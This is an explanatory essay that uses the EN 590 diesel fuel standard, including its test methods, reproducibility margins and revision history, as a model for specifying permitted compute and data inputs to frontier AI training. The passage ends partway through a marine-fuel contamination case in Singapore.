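# Fuel-quality standards such as EN 590 as a model for specifying what may go into frontier AI training

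## Diesel standards, training runs and the idea of a permitted input

EN 590 is the European standard for the diesel sold at filling stations. The 2025 English version is 22 pages long. The standard lists measurable properties of the fuel, sets a limit for each and names the laboratory test that decides disputes. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) publishes it, and its committee TC 19 drafts it. *CEN/TC 19*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives the committee's remit as sampling, testing and specifications for petroleum products and biofuels, and a system for monitoring the quality of motor fuel.

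CEN ratified its first motor-fuel standards on 16 March 1993, and every member state had adopted them by September, according to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel engines and emissions. TC 19 has revised EN 590 every few years since then. Under CEN's rules, set out in the foreword to its *Automotive fuels* (2025), the national standards bodies of 34 countries must adopt the current edition and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The 34 include countries outside the European Union, such as Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. In the UK, BSI's *Automotive fuels* (2025) reproduces the European text and adds British annexes on sampling, pump marking and climate.

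A driver can take a diesel car from Portugal to Poland and refuel on the way without testing the fuel, because sellers along the whole route follow the same list of requirements. Pumps and newer cars carry matching labels, which CEN-CENELEC's *European Labels* links to EN 590 and a few related standards. EN 590 is voluntary, but DieselNet's *EU* page on automotive diesel notes that every fuel supplier in Europe follows it, and an EU law, the Fuel Quality Directive, sets compulsory limits on some of the same properties, including sulphur content. The European Commission says the directive's limits are meant partly to protect health and the environment and partly to make sure the fuel suits engines and the filters that clean their exhaust. Member states must sample the fuel on sale each year and report what they find.

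### What happens in a training run

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models. A developer produces one in a training run, a long computation that turns a large body of data into a working model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular way, called the architecture. Training changes the parameters, which in a language model start out more or less random and produce gibberish.

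Most of that happens in pretraining. The developer collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from public sources, cleans it and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes an error, called the loss, from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on one token is usually −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when *p* is 1. The software works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

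A pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning partly corrects this by running much the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, although they cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the 1 percent figure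 is a poor guide to the newest models.

Thousands of specialised chips work in parallel during a training run. The total number of operations they perform is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed would then be the speedometer reading. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that it can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a figure that recurs in American policy, would take about ten thousand A100s a year at constant top speed.

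The two main inputs to a training run are compute and data, though skilled staff and electricity matter too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, treats compute and data as separate ways to influence AI development. It notes that compute is in some ways easier for a government to control because it is physical. Data can be harder to control because anyone can copy a text file, while chips need a building and a power supply.

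Compute and data also overlap as inputs. For a given architecture, the compute of a run depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it trains on, so a limit on compute loosely restricts the quantity of data, though not its content. Producing the data can also take compute. If a developer trains a new model on text that an older model wrote, a practice known as distillation when the older model serves as a teacher, a count that covers only the new run will miss the compute used to generate that text.

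### The permitted input

The idea is to specify compute and data for AI training as EN 590 specifies diesel. A public document would list properties of compute or data, with a limit and a test for each, and a committee would revise it on a fixed schedule. One entry might limit the total number of operations in a run, and another might limit the share of a dataset that gives instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. Computation or data that met the specification would be a permitted input, which a developer could use without negotiating each case, much as a refinery sells a batch of diesel. Anything that failed the specification would be excluded from the run.

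No published proposal appears to name EN 590 as a template for AI training. The comparison is an analytical tool, but its parts come from real proposals.

AI training has a legal threshold and proposals for measuring against it, but they come from separate sources. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and report to the authorities, though the run itself remains legal. Yet Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that there was no standardised method for counting those operations, which is roughly like having a sulphur limit with no agreed way to measure sulphur. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for a counting standard meant to work across companies and jurisdictions, but takes no position on where any threshold should lie.

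EU law sets requirements for training data but attaches no numbers to them. According to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. "High-risk" here refers to sensitive uses, such as hiring, not to the size of the training run. CEN, the organisation behind the diesel standard, already writes AI standards with its sister body CENELEC through a committee called JTC 21, and Davenport convenes one of the committee's working groups. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has 18 published standards and 35 under development. The published documents include a 2024 technical report on data governance and data quality.

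The appeal of the fuel model is clearest in comparison with earlier AI standards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that risk-management guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO, the international standards body, offers valuable general principles, but that such guidance often lacks the technical detail an assessor would need to judge compliance objectively. Two competent assessors could read the same guidance, examine the same developer and disagree, and the text would give them no way to resolve it. EN 590 has a clause for such disagreements, headed "Precision and dispute".

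### Why look at inputs at all

Diesel causes harm when it is burned, through exhaust or engine damage, and a government could in principle wait and measure the harm then. European governments do regulate exhaust, but they also check the fuel, which they can do before anyone burns it.

The case for looking at the inputs to AI starts from the same point about timing, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call "determination time" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and generally do, because they have to budget for its large cost. They can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and its effects on society can be measured only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a rule cannot sensibly require care over training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies. Heim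 and Koessler add that a developer who knows in advance that a run will be very large can protect the model from theft during training.

This would matter less if people could predict a model's abilities from its inputs, since the forecast could then replace the test. They can predict the loss fairly well, but abilities are harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real. They attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, and argue that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right about the models, but a finer measure helps a regulator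 only if someone can pick the right one beforehand, which Heim and Koessler regard as a complex problem in its own right. For many purposes, such as arithmetic, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that counts, because a nearly right answer is still wrong.

Inputs can also be easier for outsiders to check, at least in the case of compute. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread inaction. Heim and Koessler think that firms renting out computing power could verify a customer's usage without seeing the model or the data, though this would not work for a developer that owns its data centres. Data is harder to check. Bommasani and colleagues warn that even the size of a training dataset may be entirely unobservable from outside, while an independent laboratory may be able to repeat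 a test on a finished model. A finished model can therefore be easier for outsiders to check than its training data, so the case for regulating data as an input has to rest mainly on the argument from timing.

The main objection is that inputs are a poor guide to harm. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that smaller models can outperform larger ones after targeted training. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, draws a comparison with vehicles. A Ford F-150 has far more weight and power than a small Fiat, but an assessment based only on weight and power leaves out how and where people drive. The essay proposes that regulators examine whether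 a model's training data suit its intended use. Training data are also an input, so the objection counts much more against compute than against regulating inputs in general. However, the essay's proposal is hard to apply to frontier models, which have no single intended use.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the less costly and less definitive the requirement based on it should be. They consider compute a weak proxy for harm, so they would use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and base most decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using training compute alone. A specification like EN 590 is highly definitive, because a batch of diesel that fails it cannot be sold under the standard. A similar specification for AI training would need properties that track harm much more closely than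 either group believes compute does.

Diesel's sulphur content is a single number, and engineers know how sulphur affects the air and the equipment that cleans a car's exhaust. It is unclear whether compute or training data has any property that can be expressed as a single number and has effects that are as well understood.

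## How EN 590 defines and tests a property of fuel

Each entry in EN 590 has a limit and a reference test, the method used to settle disputes. The table gives nine entries for fuel sold in temperate climates. The limits and reference tests come from DieselNet, except for the minimum density. The 2025 edition, as reproduced by BSI, lowered that minimum from 820 to 815 kg/m³ for summer grades.

| Property | Limit | Reference test |
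|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | at most 10 mg/kg | ultraviolet fluorescence (EN ISO 20846) or X-ray fluorescence (EN ISO 20884) |
| Polycyclic aromatics | at most 8% by mass | liquid chromatography (EN 12916) |
| FAME (biodiesel) | at most 7.0% by volume | infrared spectrometry (EN 14078) |
| Water | at most 0.020% by mass | Karl Fischer titration (EN ISO 12937) |
| Density at 15 °C | 815 to 845 kg/m³ | oscillating U-tube (EN ISO 12185) |
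| Cold filter plugging point | at most +5 to −20 °C, depending on the climate grade | stepwise cooling (EN 116) |
| Flash point | at least 55 °C | closed cup (EN ISO 2719) |
| Lubricity | wear scar of at most 460 µm | reciprocating rig (EN ISO 12156-1) |
| Cetane number | at least 51 | test engine (EN ISO 5165) |

FAME (fatty acid methyl ester) is the common form of biodiesel, made from vegetable oils and animal fats. Polycyclic aromatics are molecules with several joined rings of carbon atoms. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a flame ignites the vapour above the fuel, so it matters mainly for safe storage. The 2025 edition also added a limit of 10,000 solid particles of 4 µm or larger per millilitre.

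### Composition, behaviour and performance

Four of these entries (sulphur, polycyclic aromatics, FAME and water) concern composition, or how much of a substance the fuel contains. To measure sulphur by ultraviolet fluorescence, a technician injects a few microlitres of fuel into a tube heated to between 1,000 and 1,100 °C and supplied with oxygen. The sulphur burns to sulphur dioxide. A drier removes the water vapour, and an ultraviolet lamp then excites the sulphur dioxide molecules. They give off light as they return to their normal state, and a detector measures this light, which increases with the amount of sulphur in the fuel.

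The method, part of ISO's *Petroleum and related products* series, includes a recipe for the standards used to calibrate the instrument. The laboratory weighs out 0.5748 g of dibenzothiophene, a pure compound that is 17.399 percent sulphur by mass, and adds solvent to fill a 100 ml flask. The solution contains 0.1 g of sulphur, or 1,000 mg per litre, and the laboratory dilutes it to make weaker standards. It can therefore check its instrument against an amount of sulphur determined by weighing.

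Density and the cold filter plugging point are physical properties of the fuel. Density is measured in kilograms per cubic metre, which are the same in every laboratory, but the cold filter plugging point depends much more on the apparatus. A technician cools the fuel in steps and tries to draw a set volume of it through a standard filter within a set time. The plugging point is the lowest temperature at which the fuel still gets through in that time. Each country picks its own grade for each season. In an older list on DieselNet, Portugal's winter diesel had to pass the filter at −10 °C and the main Finnish winter grade at −26 °C.

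The filter test is only a proxy for whether a car will run in the cold. In a test series published in 2013, the German motoring club ADAC tried commercial winter diesels in a cold chamber. Every brand beat the legal minimum by 3 to 11 degrees in the laboratory, but one of the cars stopped before the temperature fell to that minimum, presumably because the heater on its fuel filter was too small. The fuel had met its specification, so the problem was probably with the car, but a driver would have had trouble telling whether the fuel or the car was at fault. The plugging point also did not directly predict whether an engine would start.

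Lubricity and cetane number are measures of performance in a standard machine. For lubricity, the machine rubs a small steel ball back and forth against a steel disc in a bath of the fuel, and a technician measures the worn patch on the ball, called the wear scar. The size of the scar depends on the ball, the load and the length of the test as well as on the fuel, so it is not a chemical constant of the fuel.

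Flash point also depends on the apparatus used to measure it. ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026), Part 1 of ISO 4259, the standard on the precision of fuel tests, uses the term "known value" for a figure that can be calculated from how a sample was made up, and gives flash point as a property that has none. It uses "true value" for the figure that the average of single results would approach as more and more laboratories tested the fuel by one particular method. Changing the method can therefore change the true value even when the fuel stays the same.

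### The cetane engine

Diesel engines have no spark plugs. The piston compresses air until it is very hot, an injector sprays in fuel, and the fuel ignites by itself after a short ignition delay. The cetane number measures how readily this happens, and the reference test measures it in an actual engine with a single cylinder, running at a fixed speed:

1. The operator runs the engine on the sample and turns a handwheel that changes the compression ratio, which is how tightly the piston squeezes the air. More compression makes the air hotter and shortens the delay.
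2. The operator stops turning when the delay is 2.407 milliseconds and notes the position of the wheel. The odd figure comes from the geometry of the engine: at 900 revolutions a minute, the crankshaft turns through 13 degrees in that time.
3. The operator repeats the procedure with blends of two pure liquids, cetane, which ignites easily, and isocetane, which does not. The aim is to find one blend that needs slightly more compression than the sample and another that needs slightly less.
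4. The sample's cetane number follows from where its wheel position falls between those of the two blends.

The number for each blend comes from a formula, with percentages by volume:

cetane number = % cetane + 0.15 × % isocetane

Pure cetane therefore scores 100 and pure isocetane 15. An earlier reference liquid had defined zero on the scale. When isocetane replaced it, chemists let isocetane keep the value of 15 that it had on the old scale, so that existing numbers kept their meaning.

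A blend of *c* percent cetane and (100 − *c*) percent isocetane has a cetane number of *c* + 0.15 × (100 − *c*), or 15 + 0.85*c*. This equals 51 when *c* is about 42.4. EN 590 therefore requires diesel to ignite, in this engine, at least as readily as a mixture of roughly 42 percent cetane and 58 percent isocetane, though the diesel itself need not contain anywhere near 42 percent cetane.

Suppose an operator brackets a sample between blends with 40 and 45 percent cetane, which score 49.0 and 53.25. If the sample's wheel position is exactly halfway between theirs, its cetane number is about 51.1, and it narrowly passes.

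The engine is expensive and awkward to use, and the 2025 edition also lists four alternatives that are generally more precise: an engine with a fixed compression ratio and three methods that burn the fuel in a sealed chamber. CIMAC's *The Interpretation of Marine Fuel Analysis Test Results* (2024), a guideline from an international association for large engines, gives the value a single result must fall below before a buyer can say the fuel fails a minimum cetane number of 40. That value is 38.3 for the test engine and between 38.9 and 39.5 for the three chamber methods.

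The engine test is used to settle disputes, even though it is less precise than the chamber tests, because the cetane number is defined as a result from the engine. The most common chamber test uses a formula to predict that result, which is reported as a "derived" cetane number. If the formula were slightly wrong for an unusual fuel, every chamber of that design could give nearly the same wrong result.

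EN 590 also sets a minimum of 46 for the cetane index, which a laboratory calculates without an ignition test, using the fuel's density and the temperatures at which set fractions of it boil off. The calculation is inexpensive and works reasonably well for ordinary diesel. However, refiners can raise the cetane number with additives that barely affect density or boiling, and the index does not reflect the improvement. A fuel must therefore meet both the minimum index of 46 and the minimum cetane number of 51.

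### How far two laboratories may differ

Two tests of the same fuel rarely give exactly the same result. ISO 4259 defines two measures of this variation. Repeatability, *r*, applies when one operator tests the same material twice in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility, *R*, applies when two laboratories test the same material with different operators and equipment. Each is the difference that two results would exceed by chance only about 5 percent of the time. *R* is normally larger because it includes consistent differences between laboratories, which cancel out when one laboratory compares its own results.

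*R* is the one that matters in a dispute. *Why Precision Data Matters* (Manipuzha, 2026), an article for a marine insurer, points out that a laboratory with a badly calibrated instrument can get the same wrong answer all day, which would make its repeatability look excellent.

Nobody can work out *R* from the design of the instrument, so the developers of a test method have to measure it in a trial between laboratories. ISO's rules for these trials are strict:

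- At least six laboratories take part, and preferably eight or more, because some results may have to be thrown out.
- They test at least six samples, spread fairly evenly over the range that the method is meant to cover. Without data from a pilot study, the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of samples must be at least 42.
- The coordinator codes the samples so that the operators do not know what they are testing or what result to expect. Where possible each sample appears twice under different codes, so that the first result cannot influence the second.
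- The operators are people who do this kind of test routinely, and they take no longer over it than usual.
- The coordinator knows the method well but does not take part in the testing.

ISO allows operators who practised in the pilot study to take part in the main trial, but if their extra experience makes a noticeable difference, it treats this as a warning that the test method is unsatisfactory. A good method should give the same answer for any competent operator who follows the instructions, so an improvement with practice suggests that the instructions leave something out.

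Statisticians then look for results that are far out of line with the rest and ask the laboratory for an explanation. If there is a good one, they correct, replace or reject the result. Otherwise they reject it only if a formal test marks it as an outlier at the 99 percent level. They also check whether the scatter grows with the quantity measured. It often does, and *R* is then a formula rather than a single number.

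CEN (2005) reported on a trial of this sort for fuels with very little sulphur. It covered four types of instrument and 102 applications of the methods by laboratories across Europe, using eight petrol and ten diesel samples containing 1 to 55 mg/kg of sulphur. The organisers included two control samples whose sulphur content they knew from a more exact technique, so they could check whether the methods were accurate as well as consistent. The methods agreed well enough for practical use.

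A margin of error can be a measurement of how far competent people disagree, which takes the kind of effort that went into *R*, or it can be a round number that seemed reasonable to whoever wrote the rule. Either could be the source of a margin in another field, such as the 30 percent that EU guidelines allow in estimates of training compute.

### What a single result can prove

If a batch of fuel contains exactly the maximum allowed amount of a substance, half of all tests will come out above the limit. A buyer who rejected fuel on any result over the limit would therefore reject half of such batches, even though they all complied. Part 2 of ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026) covers this problem, and EN 590 incorporates its rules. In the usual case, a buyer with one result can claim the fuel has failed only if the result is beyond the limit by more than 0.59*R*.

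The 0.59 follows from the definition of *R*. Suppose that results from different laboratories follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent results then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and 95 percent of differences are smaller than 1.96 times that:

*R* = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

The buyer's question concerns one result and one direction. If the fuel sits exactly at a maximum limit, how far above the limit will a result fall only 5 percent of the time? On a bell curve the answer is 1.645σ. Since σ = *R* ÷ 2.77, the margin is

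1.645 × *R* ÷ 2.77 ≈ 0.59*R*

For a minimum limit, such as the one on cetane number, the buyer subtracts the margin instead.

Heavy marine fuel is a good example because the margin is large and disputes are expensive. The fuel can contain hard particles of refinery catalyst, which wear out engines, and laboratories detect them by measuring aluminium and silicon. A common limit is 60 mg/kg. At that level, CIMAC's tables give 0.59*R* as 12 mg/kg (*R* is about 20), so a single result proves failure only above 72 mg/kg. Manipuzha notes that a result of 65 is not a breach, although it looks like a clear one, and that claims for engine damage often depend on results between 60 and 72.

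The rule protects sellers well but often misses bad fuel. If the true value is 72, a single test will exceed 72 only half the time. In CIMAC's tables, the margin for these particles is 20 percent of the level at every limit listed. If that also holds slightly above those limits, the true value would have to reach 90, which is 50 percent above the limit, before a single test caught the fuel 95 percent of the time (90 less 20 percent is 72).

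Sellers do not get the same leeway on their own results. Under CIMAC's guideline, the seller should aim at or below the limit, and if the seller's own single test comes out at 61, the seller has to accept that the fuel has failed. To be 95 percent confident of complying, the seller would need a result no higher than 48, though this is ISO guidance, not a requirement. Manipuzha's summary of the guideline gives the seller the added 0.59*R*, but CIMAC's text does not support that reading. A seller who aimed for 72 would routinely deliver non-compliant fuel.

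The size of the margin varies enormously from one property to another. CIMAC's figures, for single results with particular test methods, include these:

| Property | Limit | A single result proves failure | Margin as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (kg/m³) | at most 900.0 | above 900.3 | 0.03% |
| FAME (% by volume) | at most 7.0 | above 7.3 | 4% |
| Cetane number | at least 40.0 | below 38.3 | 4% |
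| Aluminium plus silicon (mg/kg) | at most 60 | above 72 | 20% |
| Water (% by mass) | at most 0.020 | above 0.026 | 30% |
| Potential sediment (% by mass) | at most 0.10 | above 0.15 | 50% |

EN 590 sets the same limits on FAME and water, but its cetane minimum is higher, at 51. The engine's margin grows from 1.3 at a limit of 35 to 1.7 at 40, so it is probably wider still at 51.

The margin also depends on the method. For aluminium and silicon, a laboratory that uses atomic absorption instead of the reference test can prove failure above 67. Repeating a test in the same laboratory helps little. With the reference test, the threshold for aluminium plus silicon is still 72 after two tests. The second test averages out some of the random scatter within the laboratory, but it does not correct any error in the laboratory's calibration.

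For road diesel's sulphur limit, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 + 0.59*R* mg/kg, with *R* taken from the precision clause of the sulphur test method. If *R* at this level were 2 mg/kg, for illustration, a single result would have to exceed 11.2 mg/kg to show that the fuel was over the limit. A seller who wanted 95 percent confidence that the fuel met the limit would aim for a result of 8.8 mg/kg or lower.

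The sulphur test also has a source of error that the margin does not cover. One of the additives that refiners use to raise the cetane number contains nitrogen, which can make the detector overstate the sulphur. According to ISO, the reading for diesel with 10 mg/kg of sulphur and 2,000 mg/kg of the additive can rise by up to 1.7 mg/kg. With the illustrative *R*, a rise that large would be enough to fail a batch exactly at the limit. *R* describes random error, so laboratories have to deal with this error separately, by checking that the instrument corrects for nitrogen.

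*R* can change when a committee revises a test method, so the edition of the method matters too. A new edition of the sulphur test took effect in Estonia on 17 August 2026, according to *Petroleum and related products* (2026) from EVS, the Estonian standards body. For sulphur and the other properties that EU law regulates, EN 590 cites test methods by date, and only the edition cited applies. TC 19 promises that any newer edition it adopts will be about as accurate and at least as precise.

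Committees have to consider *R* when they set limits. The rules for the reference diesel that laboratories burn in official emission tests keep any maximum and minimum at least 4*R* apart. EN 590's density limits would easily satisfy this rule, since they are 30 kg/m³ apart and CIMAC's figures imply an *R* of about 0.5 kg/m³ for clear fuels, which makes 4*R* about 2 kg/m³. If the limits were only 1 kg/m³ apart, an honest seller and an honest buyer could dispute indefinitely whether a fuel met them.

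A result beyond the threshold is usually provisional. The seller has to test a sample kept back from the delivery. If the two sides still disagree, ISO's procedure is negotiation, followed by formal testing with the method named for disputes. Gard's *How analytical statistics lead to standard specifications*, a bulletin from another marine insurer, treats the 0.59*R* calculation as the first of four levels of assessment. Manipuzha puts a full analysis at less than 0.038 percent of the value of a 1,000-tonne delivery, so cost is rarely a reason to leave a doubtful result alone.

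### From a sample to a tank

In the sulphur test, a syringe delivers between 5 and 50 microlitres of fuel to be burned. If the fuel came from a road tanker holding 30,000 litres, that is at most one part in 600 million, but everyone involved applies the result to the whole load.

They can do so because diesel mixes evenly. ISO 4259 is written for petroleum products, "which are normally considered as homogeneous", meaning that any portion has the same properties as any other. *R* therefore describes disagreement between laboratories that have received identical material, and does not account for differences in the material itself. The previous edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2017) allowed the use of its procedures on other homogeneous products, but called for careful investigation wherever their homogeneity could be questioned. A collection of documents would need that investigation, because finding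 a thousand harmless pages reveals little about the next one.

Even fuel is only approximately uniform. Water and solid particles are heavier than diesel and tend to settle, so a sample from the bottom of a tank may contain more of both than one from the top. Volatile components evaporate from an open bottle, so the sulphur method calls for keeping samples cool and uncovering them as briefly as possible. CIMAC warns that in the marine trade, buyer and seller often take samples at different points in the delivery. Both samples may fairly represent the fuel, but the difference in location adds uncertainty that the 0.59*R* margin does not include.

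For this reason EN 590 covers sampling as well as testing. It refers to two ISO standards, EN ISO 3170 for sampling by hand and EN ISO 3171 for automatic sampling from a pipeline. National annexes add requirements. The new particle limit applies at a named place in the supply chain, the "point of particle certification", presumably because fuel can pick up particles in every pipe and tank it passes through afterwards.

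Mixing makes the fuel within a tank uniform, but fuel can still differ between tanks, so the yearly checks that EU law requires have to cover many filling stations. Mellios, Gouliarou and Vourlioti (2026), in *Fuel quality monitoring in the EU in 2024*, note that member states can use a separate standard, EN 14274, to work out the minimum number of samples from the size of the country and the statistical model they choose.

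## How the fuel standard is revised, and contaminants it missed

The sulphur limit has changed more than any other limit in EN 590 since 1993. The first edition allowed 0.2 percent by mass (2,000 mg/kg), 200 times the present limit. The table follows DieselNet's history. The Euro stages are EU limits on the exhaust emissions of new vehicles. People often name a grade of diesel after the stage it accompanied, as in "Euro 3 diesel", although neither EN 590 nor the emission rules use those names.

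| Edition | Maximum sulphur (mg/kg) | Euro stage | Other limits in that edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 2,000 | Euro 1 | cetane number at least 49 |
| 1996 | 500 | Euro 2 | cetane number at least 49 |
| 1999 | 350 | Euro 3 | cetane number at least 51, polycyclic aromatics at most 11% |
| 2004 | 50 | Euro 4 | FAME at most 5% |
| 2009 | 10 | Euro 5 | FAME at most 7%, polycyclic aromatics at most 8% |

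The 1996 date for the sulphur limit of 500 mg/kg is doubtful, because the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 590:1998* (1998) lists editions from 1993, 1998 and 1999 but none from 1996. The limit may have applied through EU law before it was added to the standard. The 2013, 2022 and 2025 editions kept the sulphur limit at 10 mg/kg. CEN also amended the standard between editions, in 2010 and 2017.

### Sulphur and the exhaust

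Carmakers meet the stricter Euro stages partly with catalysts, coated surfaces in the exhaust where pollutants react to form less harmful gases. Sulphur compounds stick to these surfaces and stop them working properly. The European Commission's *Quality of petrol and diesel fuel used for road transport* (2012) cites this as an example of how fuel outside the limits leads to more air pollution. Limiting sulphur therefore also reduces pollutants that contain no sulphur.

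Neither carmakers nor refiners could easily have moved first. A car with the new equipment needed low-sulphur fuel wherever it refuelled, and refiners had little reason to pay for removing sulphur while few cars needed it. The EU changed its fuel and vehicle-emission rules together. The 350 mg/kg sulphur limit arrived with Euro 3 in 2000, and the 50 mg/kg limit with Euro 4 on 1 January 2005. From then on, diesel with at most 10 mg/kg of sulphur also had to be on sale across each country, four years before that became the limit for all road diesel. According to the Commission, the average sulphur content of diesel fell from 223 mg/kg in 2001 to 113 in 2004, 25 in 2005 and 8 in 2009.

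Diesel lubricates the pump and injectors it flows through, largely because it contains traces of compounds that cling to metal. The refinery process that removes sulphur also removes many of these compounds, so very clean fuel can wear out a pump. A higher sulphur limit would have harmed the catalysts again, so CEN limited wear directly. The limit, a maximum wear scar of 460 µm, appears in DieselNet's table for the 1999 edition but not in the one for 1993. Refiners can usually meet it with a small dose of additive.

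Biodiesel (FAME) also interfered with the tests. The 2009 edition raised the FAME limit to 7 percent and introduced a revised test for polycyclic aromatics that could distinguish them from FAME. A second revision made the test for total contamination more precise on fuel containing FAME, while the contamination limit stayed at 24 mg/kg. A new ingredient can make an old test unreliable even when there is no reason to change the limit.

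### The voluntary standard and the binding directive

The Fuel Quality Directive (98/70/EC, since amended several times) sets compulsory limits on the fuel properties that most affect exhaust emissions. DieselNet's table of the directive's diesel limits has only six entries: cetane number, density, sulphur, polycyclic aromatics, FAME and the temperature by which 95 percent of the fuel has boiled off. The EU leaves most other properties that matter to the engine, including lubricity, water content and behaviour in the cold, to EN 590.

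The directive and EN 590 do not always agree. The directive has allowed 10 percent FAME since 2023, while EN 590 still allows 7. Many cars cannot use the 10 percent blend, so suppliers must keep a 7 percent grade available across the EU. The directive can also be stricter than the standard: it requires a cetane number of at least 51, while EN 590 lets some arctic grades go as low as 47. BSI warns in its edition of EN 590 that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

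In 2009 the EU also added a greenhouse gas target to the directive. Suppliers had to cut the life-cycle emissions of their fuel by at least 6 percent by the end of 2020. A laboratory cannot measure these emissions by testing a sample, because two chemically identical litres of fuel can have very different histories. The EU has since removed the target from the directive and set a new one in its renewable energy law, as the European Commission's *Fuel quality* page explains.

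Member states have reported on fuel quality for every year since 2001. In 2009, the first year of the 10 mg/kg sulphur limit, ten countries found no diesel sample outside the limits. The others recorded 170 failures on sulphur, 34 on the 95 percent boiling point and 10 on cetane number. In a few countries, a small number of very high readings raised the average sulphur content above the limit. The Commission knew of no harmful effect on engines or emissions from any of these failures. For 2008, its report, reproduced by EU Monitor, found just over 1 percent of samples over a limit.

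The system depends on governments, and some have been lax. Brannigan, Glenn and colleagues (2009), in *EU Fuel Quality Monitoring*, noted that the UK and Malta submitted their 2007 results more than seven months late and several countries took too few samples at filling stations. Luxembourg took no samples in 2009. Each country also sets its own penalties.

These results are good evidence that European diesel meets the directive's six limits, but they don't cover anything else in the fuel. From 2014, a contaminant outside those limits was wrecking injectors.

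### The particle limit of 2025

In a technical report of November 2020, CEN described a growing number of warranty claims for fuel injectors at vehicle makers including Daimler, DAF, PSA and Volvo. In 71 percent of PSA's cases a warning light came on and the engine lost power, and in 21 percent the engine shut down while the car was moving. One affected vehicle had been driven only 4,451 km.

The claims were concentrated in certain regions. Daimler's claim rate in the affected parts of Great Britain was 13 times the rate elsewhere in the country, and almost four-fifths of DAF's German failures were in northern Germany. A fault in the engines would presumably have appeared wherever the manufacturers sold them. According to BSI's summary of the report, the cause was erosion by hard particles less than 4 µm across, which came from outside the injection equipment.

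EN 590 already limited total contamination, but by mass, and small particles weigh very little. A silica sphere 4 µm across weighs about 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ g, so ten thousand of them in each millilitre of fuel would weigh roughly 1 mg per kilogram of fuel. Fuel could contain more than twenty times as many and still meet the limit of 24 mg/kg.

In Zurich in October 2017, engineers told a CEN working group about the damage, and CEN formed a task force in January 2018. The 2022 edition of EN 590 still had no limit on the number of particles. A limit appeared in the draft that CEN sent out for comment in June 2024, and CEN approved the final text on 6 July 2025, about eleven years after the first failures. National bodies had until January 2026 to adopt it. Slovenia's edition took effect in October 2025, but BSI did not publish the British edition until 30 April 2026.

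CEN's test for the new limit of 10,000 particles per millilitre is IP 630, which has two procedures. Procedure A counts every particle. Procedure B first adds solvents and counts only the particles that don't dissolve, which the standard defines as hard particles. Procedure A is quicker, and its count should normally be at least as high as B's, so a fuel that passes A will almost certainly pass B.

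The limit has two weaknesses. It applies to particles of 4 µm and over, although BSI's summary attributes the problem to smaller ones. The larger particles must therefore serve as a proxy, perhaps because ordinary counters cannot count the smaller ones reliably. The limit also applies only where fuel is produced in a CEN country or enters one from outside. Sellers need not repeat the count after moving fuel between CEN countries or blending it with other compliant diesel, so the standard does not require a check for particles that enter the fuel later.

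The 2025 edition also made smaller changes. It added another method for measuring viscosity and defined several terms for the first time. The British annex dropped a national requirement on how readily fuel blocks a filter, which shows that requirements can be removed as well as added. Some diesel is known to leave deposits in engines, but the standard sets no limit for this. According to a note in the standard, nobody has yet developed a test suitable for routine use.

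### Marine fuel in Singapore

ISO 8217 is the international specification for ships' fuel. On 14 March 2022 Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority (MPA) learned that ships in the port had taken on heavy fuel oil containing high concentrations of chlorinated organic compounds, including dichloroethane and tetrachloroethylene. About 200 ships had received the fuel, and about 80 of them reported trouble with their fuel pumps and engines.

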